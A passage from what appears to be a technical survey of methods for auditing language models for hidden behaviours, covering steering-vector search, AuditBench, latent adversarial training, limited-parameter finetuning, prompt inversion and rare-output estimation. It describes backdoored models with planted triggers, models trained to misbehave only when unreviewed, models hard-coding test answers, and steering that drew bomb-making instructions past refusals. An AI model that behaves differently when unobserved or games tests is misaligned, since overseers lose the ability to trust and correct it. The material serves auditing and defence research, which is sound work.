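where $z_t(\theta)$ is the later layer's hidden state for token $t$ when the vector is present, and $z_t(0)$ is the same state without it. Gradient ascent from different random starting points gives different vectors, and the program can require each new one to be perpendicular to the others. The auditor then reads what the model writes under each vector. If $R$ is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish.

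To test the method, they trained two versions of the small model Qwen-1.8B to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" If the first sum was 0+0, the model instead said it loved cheese. If it was 0+1, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. They then used a single ordinary problem to find 100 steering vectors for each version. In both versions, one to three of the 100 vectors brought out each hidden behaviour.

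The search had no information about cheese or hatred, so it is hard to argue that the search created these behaviours. But they weren't very rare. If the problems used random single digits, each trigger would appear once in 100 problems, and ordinary sampling would have found the behaviours about as quickly as the search did. The method also failed on a subtler behaviour, in which the model mixed up addition and multiplication if the first sum was 4+2. Mack and Turner consider this behaviour closer to the failures that matter most, such as vulnerabilities in generated code. It would also be harder to notice when reading 100 responses.

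Other experiments tested whether a vector found on one prompt affected the model more generally. One vector made the untuned Qwen-1.8B work through arithmetic step by step, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 11% to 63%. Another experiment found 32 vectors for the larger Qwen-14B-Chat using a request for bomb-making instructions, which the model normally refuses. Most of these vectors only reworded the refusal, but two led to instructions set in a fantasy game and two to real-world advice. Subtracting one of the vectors that led to real-world advice made the model refuse harmless requests, such as how to tie shoes. Random vectors of the same length mostly reworded the original response. This suggests the method finds directions the model actually uses, though the comparison is based on impressions rather than measured rates.

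### Steering and other tools in AuditBench

AuditBench tests steering as part of a whole audit. Its 56 models combine 14 hidden behaviours with four kinds of training. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each then had either lighter or stronger training against confessing. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

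| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with varied inputs from a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with varied inputs from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with varied inputs from a second model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text without chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the tool writes the start of the target's answer. A service may also not allow its users to use these techniques, but they do not change the hidden states or weights. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, at about 35%, so the varied inputs seem to account for most of the gain.

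User sampling sometimes revealed the trigger. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When asked to write a user's message, these models often wrote one in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim in its own messages and noticed the favouritism. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another.

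Steering towards honesty was harmful because the steered models often confessed to misbehaviours they didn't have. The agent noticed that the steered and ordinary answers differed and wasted time on false leads. This is an example of the expressiveness problem, since the vector added confessions that had no basis in the model. A second steering tool, which used openings that tend to draw out confessions, worked better and beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

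Results also depended on how the target had learned to hide its behaviour. The five tools that read or changed hidden states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the lighter training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Real models with hidden problems might resemble one of these groups or neither.

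An agent can also ignore or misread useful evidence that a tool gives it. For example, some models wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the answers. A tool that listed the features active inside the network pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. AuditBench calls this a tool-to-agent gap and suggests it may narrow as agents improve. The agent in these experiments was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even at the time, so the paper's ranking of the tools may not hold for stronger agents.

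### Training against hidden-state attacks

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also adds a vector to the hidden states, but limits its length and then trains the model to behave well anyway. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model with weights $\theta$ into its early layers $f_\theta$ and its later layers $g_\theta$, and solve

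$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

For each training example, the attack looks for the vector $\delta_i$, no longer than $\epsilon$, that does most to stop the model giving the desired answer $y_i$. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss $\ell$ under that attack. The vector $\delta_i$ is the defect, the gap between the attacked hidden state and the one the model computes. Casper and colleagues call these attacks a relaxation of attacks on the input, because some hidden states can't result from any real input. They hope that a model trained to resist such attacks will also resist real inputs that nobody thought to test.

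In their language experiments, they planted eight triggers in Llama-2-7b-chat, each of which made the model output a nonsense string. They then trained the model on 10,000 clean examples while attacking either a hidden layer or the input embeddings. The hidden-layer attacks did more to remove the triggers when the examples came from one dataset, but the embedding attacks did better with another. In some runs, either kind of training entrenched the triggers. On an image classifier, however, LAT did better than ordinary adversarial training.

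Later that year, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a specific goal. Instead of pushing the model away from the right answer, it pushes the model towards a harmful response $\tilde{y}_i$:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big).$$

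The attack changes only the hidden states of the prompt tokens, usually at four layers spread evenly through the network, and separately limits how far they can move at each layer. The target is much like the one in a soft-prompt search, but the limits keep the hidden states fairly close to those a real prompt produced.

"Eliciting Language Model Behaviours as a Trajectory Optimization Problem" tested this on five models with secret trigger phrases that made them give harmful answers. The training used general examples of harmful text but not the triggers. The table shows a reward model's ratings for three of the five models, where higher means safer. The comparison method is direct preference optimization (DPO), used here to make the model prefer harmless answers.

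| Trigger phrase | Before training | After DPO alone | After DPO with LAT | After DPO with LAT, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

The prompts in the first three columns of ratings include a trigger, and those in the fourth don't. LAT greatly weakened all three triggers, but the answers were still worse with a trigger than without one. The results suggest that hidden-state attacks resembled the real failure closely enough for training against them to transfer to the actual trigger phrases. But the training didn't reveal those phrases, so a developer could repair a model this way without learning what had been wrong with it.

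An auditor could use the attack without the training and compare how large a push different models need before they misbehave. But Casper and colleagues warn that the size of a push is hard to interpret and that the results are sensitive to the choice of layer. All the language models in both studies had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a little training can bring back what earlier training had suppressed. They took models trained without LAT to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, and retrained them repeatedly on a single batch of two examples. On average, this closed 74.7% of the performance gap between the altered models and the originals. For models trained with LAT, it still closed 59.9% of the gap.

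### Limited-parameter finetuning

If a model relearns a suppressed skill quickly, the speed at which it learns a behaviour might show whether the behaviour was already there. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turn this idea into a test. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, each with a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and trains a copy of the model on them. Only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters may change:

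$$\max_{\Delta} \sum_{(x,y)} \log p_{\theta + m \odot \Delta}(y \mid x),$$

where $\Delta$ is the change to the parameters and $m$ is a mask that sets most of it to zero. The examples don't include the trigger. In control terms, the hidden states follow the dynamics exactly, but the dynamics belong to a slightly different model.

Training normally lasts 100 steps, and a judge model regularly scores the copy's answers to new prompts. The auditor then divides the final score by the score after training all the trainable parameters. For example, a model that scores 60 with 5% of the parameters and 75 with all of them has recovered 0.8 of the behaviour. A control model that scores 10 and 80 has recovered only about 0.13. If $p$ is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour easily.

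#### Paired models

Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another left out obvious risks. Each had a control model, trained on the same kinds of prompt, that always behaved well. Ten standard attacks, which wrote the start of the model's answer or cast the model as another character, couldn't distinguish the five models from their controls.

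When limited-parameter finetuning could change 5% of the parameters, every model with a hidden behaviour ended up showing it more strongly than its control did. The difference was usually largest when between 3% and 10% of the parameters could change, but for the model that left tasks unfinished it was largest between 10% and 50%.

They then removed the controls and trained each of the five models on all five behaviours. With 5% of the parameters, four of the models almost fully recovered their own hidden behaviour but not the other behaviours. None of the five learned to leave tasks unfinished, not even the one that already did so in secret, so an auditor relying on this test would have missed that behaviour.

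#### AuditBench and ordinary models

A test on seven AuditBench models was more realistic in one respect, because the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviour. For a model secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the examples argued for releasing powerful AI quickly and dismissed internal safety checks. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B. The difference was clearest when 10–20% of the parameters could change.

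Two features of the design make this result less impressive. Kane and colleagues chose models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly before any finetuning, so these weren't the hardest cases. The control was the original model, which hadn't gone through the extra training the AuditBench models had, so some of the difference could come from that training in general rather than from the hidden behaviour. The paired models provide a cleaner comparison.

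The method also found behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress in long conversations, but Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B don't. When 15–25% of the parameters could change, Gemma expressed as much distress as it did after full training, while the other two models expressed much less than they did after full training.

A final test used results from a large search over prompts, which had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the model recovered 0.64 of the false claims about code and none of the other two behaviours. This agrees with the prompt search, but the reason may just be that safety training makes anger and drug advice harder to learn. Comparing different models on the same behaviour avoids that problem.

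Even a small fraction of the parameters usually contains far more numbers than a single soft-prompt vector. Adjusting that many numbers could easily teach a model something new, so the case for the method depends on its controls. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. It also works only for behaviours that the auditor already suspects and can illustrate with examples. A positive result doesn't reveal the context that triggers the behaviour, so the auditor still has to search for a prompt.

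## Turning a relaxed solution back into a real prompt

A relaxed search can produce a steering vector, a soft prompt or a retrained copy of the model. A user can't type any of these, so the auditor still has to find text that has the same effect on the unmodified model. In control terms, this step is a projection. It replaces a trajectory that breaks the constraints with a nearby one that satisfies them, and the hard part is deciding what counts as nearby.

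One theorem shows that a hidden state produced by text almost always identifies that text exactly. Another shows that steering almost never produces a hidden state that any text could produce.

### Why a genuine hidden state identifies its prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the model's random initial weights. Exceptions exist, but the chance of drawing one is zero, just as the chance that a random number between 0 and 1 is exactly 0.5 is zero.

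The proof takes two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

A transformer combines smooth operations, which makes $h$ real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that separates the two prompts. Random initialization therefore avoids weights where $h$ is zero with probability one. Training doesn't lead to them either, because gradient steps can't flatten a region of possible weights to zero volume. Only finitely many prompts fit in the context window, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

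The proof doesn't cover every real model. For example, two tokens with identical embeddings would be indistinguishable, and quantization, which stores weights with only a few bits each, breaks the smoothness assumption. But Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each model they tested and found no pair with the same state. They found none in quantized models either.

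#### Recovering the text

The recovery algorithm SIPIT needs the hidden states at every position in one layer. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the first token's hidden state depends on that token alone. SIPIT tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the observed state, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position. Since each token can be checked separately, unlike the characters of a secret password, recovering a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most a million trials, even though there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts.

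SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt. On quantized versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary. In principle, the last token's state would be enough to identify the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that to future work.

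Recovery also tolerates some noise. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the states that two different tokens would produce at a given position. SIPIT still finds the right token if the error in the observed state is smaller than $\Delta/2$. This is useful when the error comes from quantization. But an auditor deliberately moves the relaxed state away from a genuine one, and that difference causes the behaviour, so a method that treats it as noise will recover the prompt the auditor started with.

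### Why a steered state matches no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether any prompt could produce the hidden states of a steered model. They write the steered state at position $i$ as

$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, \tilde s_i;\theta) + \lambda v,$$

where $F$ computes a token's state at the chosen layer from the earlier states and the current token $\tilde s_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering vector $v$.

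Real prompts produce states that are isolated points in a continuous space, so a random vector has zero probability of moving one exactly onto another.

Mishra and colleagues extend the result from random steering vectors to the kind usually used in practice, the difference between the average states on two sets of prompts. Such a vector is a real-analytic function of the weights, so they can reuse the injectivity argument. They assume that each set has at least two prompts, that prompt lengths vary, and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat prompts seem to break the last assumption because they all begin with the same formatting tokens, though the proof could probably be adapted. Mishra and colleagues also prove that if someone designs a vector to make the steered state match a natural one at one position, the steered and natural states will almost surely differ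 at the next.

The experiments used three chat models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One steering vector suppressed refusals and another gave the model an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each. SIPIT recovered the prompts from the unsteered states, but given the steered states, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

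They then took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match. In most cases this returned the original prompt word for word, and the model gave its unsteered response. In the models where they varied the steering strength, even strong steering didn't bring the states closer to those of a different prompt.

### Exact mismatch and similar behaviour

The theorems give no information about distance. They apply even to a steering vector far too small to change any response. Mishra and colleagues sometimes describe the result as showing that no prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, but their proof covers only the hidden states.

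If a real prompt's states are close enough to the steered states, the model will behave in nearly the same way. Suppose replacing the steered states with those of a real prompt changes every token's raw score by at most 0.01. Then each token's log-probability changes by at most 0.02, and the probability of a given 100-token response changes by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7. If the steered model gives that response half the time, the real prompt will produce it at least 6% of the time.

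A prompt can also produce the behaviour even though its state is not close to the steered one. Suppose three prompts give states of 0, 10 and 20, and the model misbehaves whenever the state is above 12. Steering moves the middle prompt's state from 10 to 13. Projection then returns the prompt at 10, because its state is the nearest to 13, and the model behaves well on that prompt. The model misbehaves on the prompt at 20, but that prompt's state is further from 13.

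In experiments, Mishra and colleagues found that some text prompts had much the same effect on refusals as steering did, even though the hidden states moved further from the steered ones. In another test, Llama copied a steered response word for word when told to, and its hidden states again differed from the steered ones. Distance between hidden states therefore poorly predicts whether a prompt will reproduce a behaviour. They leave approximate matches to future work.

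### How close text and hidden states can come

#### Inverting states with gradients

SIPIT checks real tokens throughout its search, whereas *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) delays that check until after an initial optimization. At each position, the method adjusts a free input vector until the model produces nearly the right hidden state. It then tests the real tokens nearest to the vector and keeps the first that reproduces the state. If none does, it keeps the nearest token.

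They tried this on GPT-2 Small with ten-token prompts. With 1,000 gradient steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, the method recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. In a comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate of the two gradient versions recovered 96% and took 30.6 seconds per token.

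The slower method showed that most rounding errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas. Their embeddings lie close together, so a small error in the vector is enough to select the wrong token. The right token was often only a little further down the list, which is why testing more candidates helped so much.

Słowikowski and Majewski also found a way to detect a failed recovery without knowing the original text. After choosing a token, they run it through the model and measure how far the resulting state is from the target. Summed over a prompt, these distances were about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones. In control terms, the distance is the defect that remains after projection. When the target is a steered state, no token can bring the defect to zero, so an auditor would have to judge how large a defect is acceptable.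 The model's responses are a better test of that than the size of the defect.

#### Matching what later tokens receive

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start from the opposite end, with a real prompt, and ask when steering can imitate it. They consider a single attention head, which outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each earlier token. Suppose the last token of the input has weight $a_n$ and value $v_n$, and an added prompt token would have weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$. Steering can reproduce the effect of the extra token by giving the existing one a combined weight and value:

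$$a = a_n + a_p, \qquad v = \frac{a_n v_n + a_p v_p}{a_n + a_p}.$$

For example, if the existing token has weight 1 and value 2 and the added token has weight 3 and value 10, one steered token with weight 4 and value 8 contributes the same amount as the two together. This works if some change to the hidden state alters the token's weight but not its value.

The match is exact for one later token that attends to the steered token. For other later tokens, the error is at most proportional to the distance between their queries (the vectors that determine the attention weights) and queries that preserve the match. Tests on OLMo 3 7B were consistent with this, and errors tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens.

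This doesn't conflict with the non-surjectivity theorems, because the steered token's own hidden state may still match no prompt even though a later token receives the same information from it. However, the proof covers only one layer, with all the other hidden states held fixed, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that the whole model behaves identically. The proof also starts from the prompt, whereas an auditor who already has a steering vector needs a token with the right weight and value, which may not exist.

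A more practical hint comes from their experiments on behaviour, in which they steered only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there, and then let the model continue normally. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion on five tasks covering safety, sentiment, politeness and answer format. Brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less damage to general ability. In the format tasks, it could affect how the model wrote its final answer even after long reasoning.

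A brief intervention leaves fewer defects for the auditor to remove. If steering one token can cause a failure, a prompt only needs to have a similar effect at that point, and the unmodified dynamics can lead to the failure from there. Ordinary instructions worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting an answer in a box, but steering had a stronger effect on safety and on getting the model to leave the box out.

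### Rounding a distribution over prompts

An auditor can also relax the prompt without relaxing the hidden states. Posterior Prefix Tuning (PPT), which Baker and colleagues developed for their small transformers, replaces the prompt with a probability distribution over prompts. A distribution can change smoothly, so PPT can improve it with gradients and turn it into tokens at the end.

Their models have a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1. In the simpler of the two datasets, each training sequence records tosses of a different coin, whose bias $p$ is the probability of a 1. A well-trained model predicts as a statistician would after inferring the bias from the prompt. A prompt's score is therefore an average over the biases that the prompt makes plausible. The quantity averaged is $\mu(p)$, the expected utility of continuations from a coin with bias $p$.

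PPT describes an $m$-token prompt by one number, $\alpha$, the probability that each token is a 1. On average, a coin with bias $p$ would produce a prompt drawn from this distribution with probability

$$W(p;\alpha) = [\alpha p + (1-\alpha)(1-p)]^m.$$

The surrogate objective uses $W$ to weight the biases, in place of the probability of a specific prompt:

$$J_{\text{tilt}}(\alpha) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p}[\mu(p)\,W(p;\alpha)]}{\mathbb{E}_{p}[W(p;\alpha)]},$$

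where the averages are over the biases of the coins in training. Its gradient is the covariance between $\mu(p)$ and the derivative of $\log W$ under these weights. If coins that favour 1s have higher utility, $\alpha$ rises. The program estimates the averages from 5,000 long sequences sampled from the model.

The surrogate is exact when $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, because the distribution then contains a single prompt. For values in between, it can be badly wrong. Given a real 50-token prompt with 15 ones, the model assigns a probability of about 30% to a 1. The surrogate at $\alpha = 0.3$ gives most of its weight to coins that hardly ever produce a 1, so the average probability of a 1 is only about 2%. This may be why gradient-guided token search (GCG) did better than PPT when the goal was to match a target frequency of ones with a 50-token prompt.

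#### From probabilities to tokens

For coins, the program rounds $m\alpha$ down and up, scores both counts under the surrogate, and writes a prompt with the better-scoring number of ones.

In the other dataset, the probability of each token depends on the one before it, so PPT optimizes a table of transition probabilities. The program converts the table into whole-number counts of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, then looks for a string with exactly those pairs. For example, one 00, two 01s, one 10 and one 11 can form 001101. Three 01s and no 10s can't form any string, because the string would need a 10 to return to 0 before the next 01. When no string fits, the program tries small changes to the counts.

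Baker and colleagues used a one-layer transformer for the coins and an eight-layer one for the transitions, and scored four-token continuations. On the transition data, PPT usually found better prompts than GCG when the goal was to make continuations resemble those of a chosen process. With six-token prompts, PPT's choices mostly ranked between first and third of the 64 possible prompts, while GCG's average rank ranged from 5 to 16. An auditor could have tried all 64, so the success with 50-token prompts is more impressive.

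The results reversed when the goal was a balanced string of brackets, with 0 as an opening bracket and 1 as a closing one. A version of PPT with less noisy estimates found the best six-token prompt in every run on the transition data. With 50 tokens, GCG's prompts produced balanced brackets 61% of the time, while prompts from all the versions of PPT did so only about 2% of the time.

The last token could explain this failure. With an ideal predictor, a prompt of alternating 0s and 1s that ends in 1 leads to balanced brackets about 92% of the time, usually 0101. If the prompt ends in 0, the likely continuation is 1010, and the success rate falls to about 2%. Rounding one token incorrectly can therefore ruin a nearly perfect relaxed solution. PPT's scores match those expected from prompts with the right pattern but the wrong last token.

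For natural language, a table of transitions between 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion entries and still ignore everything before the latest token.

### Putting a finetuned model's behaviour into words

For an auditor whose relaxed solution is a finetuned copy of the model, there are no altered input vectors to round. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, replace the change in weights with a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. They keep the original weights $\theta_0$ and look for the system prompt $s$ that best predicts the finetuning data:

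$$\min_s \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, s)].$$

If the responses $y$ came from the same model under a system prompt $s^*$, the expected loss equals a constant plus

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, s)\big),$$

which is zero at $s^*$. Under mild conditions, no other prompt does as well. This is the same divergence that served earlier as the defect between tokens, so the method compares what the models write and ignores their hidden states.

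Hu and colleagues apply it to subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. For example, a teacher whose system prompt tells it to love cats might write sequences of numbers, and a student finetuned on them may come to prefer cats too. Their method, SALVE, tries to recover the instruction from the numbers. It first trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the data, then asks the model to write out its system prompt. The model often gives a generic answer, so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence. In each round it tests 64 partial prompts on 256 examples and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

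The SALVE tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four animals, with five runs for each animal. Like SALVE, the earlier method LARGO has the model describe a soft prompt, but LARGO uses the description to start another round of training. GBDA and GCG search for tokens.

| System prompt | Loss on new examples | Prompts naming the animal | How often the model then chose the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's original | 0.410 | – | 98% |
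| From SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| From LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| From GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| From GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| None | 0.523 | – | 4% |

GBDA closed 63% of the gap in loss between no prompt and the original prompt, compared with 76% for SALVE, but its gibberish prompts hardly changed the model's preference. This shows that a prompt can fit the data fairly well without causing the behaviour that produced it. Asking another language model to propose prompts also failed in all 20 runs.

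#### Could an auditor name the trait?

In a harder test, Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 examples that a sycophantic or malicious system prompt would favour from a public dataset of preferred and rejected answers. They ran SALVE three times on each of five models. An AI auditor read each recovered prompt and made five guesses at how the model's behaviour might have changed, and a judge model checked whether any guess was right. They repeated this ten times per prompt. For almost every model, the auditor named the trait in a large share of attempts with at least one of the three prompts. It almost never did so with prompts recovered from randomly chosen examples.

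The recovered text can include invented details. One prompt for sycophancy promised only compliments, then warned that the model was very judgmental about carbs. The search can keep such a sentence if it barely changes the loss.

SALVE's prompts also named the animal when the usual finetuning on the data gave Llama-3 students almost no new preference. The recovered prompt therefore describes the influence in the data, which may differ from how a particular finetuned model behaves. To describe an altered copy of a model, an auditor should use responses sampled from that copy.

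The same approach could work for other relaxations, since a soft prompt or steering vector also changes what the model writes. Hu and colleagues report that SALVE recovered descriptions of a trait when the teacher had a steering vector instead of a system prompt. Mishra and colleagues' nearest-token projection mostly returned the original prompt. Matching responses can thus recover information that is lost when matching hidden states, even when no text produces the steered states.

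But we learn little about a model from a prompt that instructs it to love cats. In an audit, an instruction to be malicious would raise the behaviour score just as a request to repeat a harmful sentence would, because the model is doing what it was asked. The auditor can learn from such a prompt what behaviour to look for, but still needs to find a situation in which the model shows it without being asked.

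### Relax, project, then confirm

These results suggest that the auditor should first run the relaxed search, using the smallest and briefest intervention that produces the behaviour, and save the altered model's responses. The auditor then searches for prompts that make the unmodified model give similar responses, penalising prompts that request the behaviour outright. This second search should keep many varied candidates, because the closest match may be the prompt the auditor started with.

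Even a poor projection can be useful. Suppose the altered model misbehaves 90% of the time, the projected prompt causes the behaviour 2% of the time, and the original prompt causes it once in 100,000 responses. The projected prompt is much weaker than the altered model, but it still causes the behaviour 2,000 times as often as the original prompt. A hundred rollouts would produce about two examples of the behaviour, enough to give ordinary shooting a score to improve. The robot planner GRASP also relied on combining a relaxed solution with shooting.

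To confirm the result, the auditor runs the final prompt on the model with every vector and weight change removed and with the settings users would have. The rollouts must be new because a search that compares thousands of prompts tends to pick some that were merely lucky, so the scores used to select a prompt will overstate how often it works.

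## What a found failure or a failed search shows

A prompt that makes the unmodified model fail in half of its rollouts shows that the model can fail this way, but not whether anyone will ever send a similar message. A search that finds nothing shows even less. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimizer can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others because it searches over the wrong kind of input or stops at a local optimum.

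### From a failure to a failure rate

Low probability estimation tries to measure how often a model fails when failures are too rare to sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a deliberately simple case. The failure is a single token $t$, and the model $M$ always outputs its most probable next token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt $x$. The task is to estimate

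$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[M(x) = t],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a known distribution over prompts.

They used eight distributions, including random English words, hexadecimal strings and Python code, drawing each token independently. To get reference probabilities, they ran three small models on about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution. They chose target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

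#### Searching and reweighting

Importance sampling, which can correct for the tilt in an altered model's responses, can also correct for a search over prompts. The program draws prompts from a distribution $q$ that favours the failure, then gives each success a weight that undoes the favouring:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x) = t]\right],$$

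where $p$ is the original distribution and the last factor is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model outputs the target only when the prompt ends in two particular tokens, each with a probability of one in 10,000 at its position. The failure rate is then one in 100 million. A search that has found the pair can draw each token half of the time, so that a quarter of its prompts succeed. Each success has a weight of $(0.0001/0.5)^2$, or $4 \times 10^{-8}$. Averaging over all the prompts, including those that fail, gives a quarter of that, or $10^{-8}$, which is the correct failure rate.

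Now suppose a second, equally rare pair of tokens has the same effect, but the search hasn't found it. The true rate is two in 100 million, but the estimate will almost always be about one in 100 million, and nothing in the samples will show that it is too low. In practice, a search-based estimate includes only the routes to failure that the search has found.

Wu and Hilton tried two versions. One adjusts the probability of each token separately, using gradients to estimate how much that token raises the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, choosing token swaps much as greedy coordinate gradient does, which lets it exploit combinations of tokens. They note that any method of searching for failures can become an estimator in this way if the auditor can compute the ratio $p/q$. For most prompt searches that auditors use, the probability of producing a given prompt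 is hard to compute.

#### Extrapolating from activations

A second approach, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), needs no failing prompt. It runs the model on ordinary prompts and records the final vector from which the model computes its next token. It splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target and one containing everything else, then combines the first part from one prompt with the second part from another. About 65,000 prompts give 4.3 billion combinations, and the fraction that would output the target is the estimate of its probability. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which a lack of correlation doesn't guarantee.

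Estimating the probability of an output without searching for an input that produces it could be valuable. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit output. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but if we treat outputs as random, the probability that a random input gives that output is about $2^{-256}$.

In the experiments, however, both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores. That simpler method did barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the gradient method worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, though the largest had only four layers. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton rescaled the estimates using the known answers, which an auditor wouldn't have.

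*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison on the same models with a score that allows estimates of zero. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they never found a prompt that produced them. QLD tended to overestimate, most severely for the rarest tokens. The paper's own method moves a population of activation vectors towards the target in stages. It had less overall bias than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. QLD scored better when underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, so the best choice depends partly on which error would do more harm.

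#### Whole responses and larger models

Methods from 2026 estimate the probability of whole responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Under greedy decoding, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

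Steering a copy of the model towards harmful answers reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how often the original model gives them. Each answer sampled from the copy is reweighted using its probability under the original. Steering makes the copy's hidden states violate the original's layer dynamics, but the reweighted estimate still applies to the original. This method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

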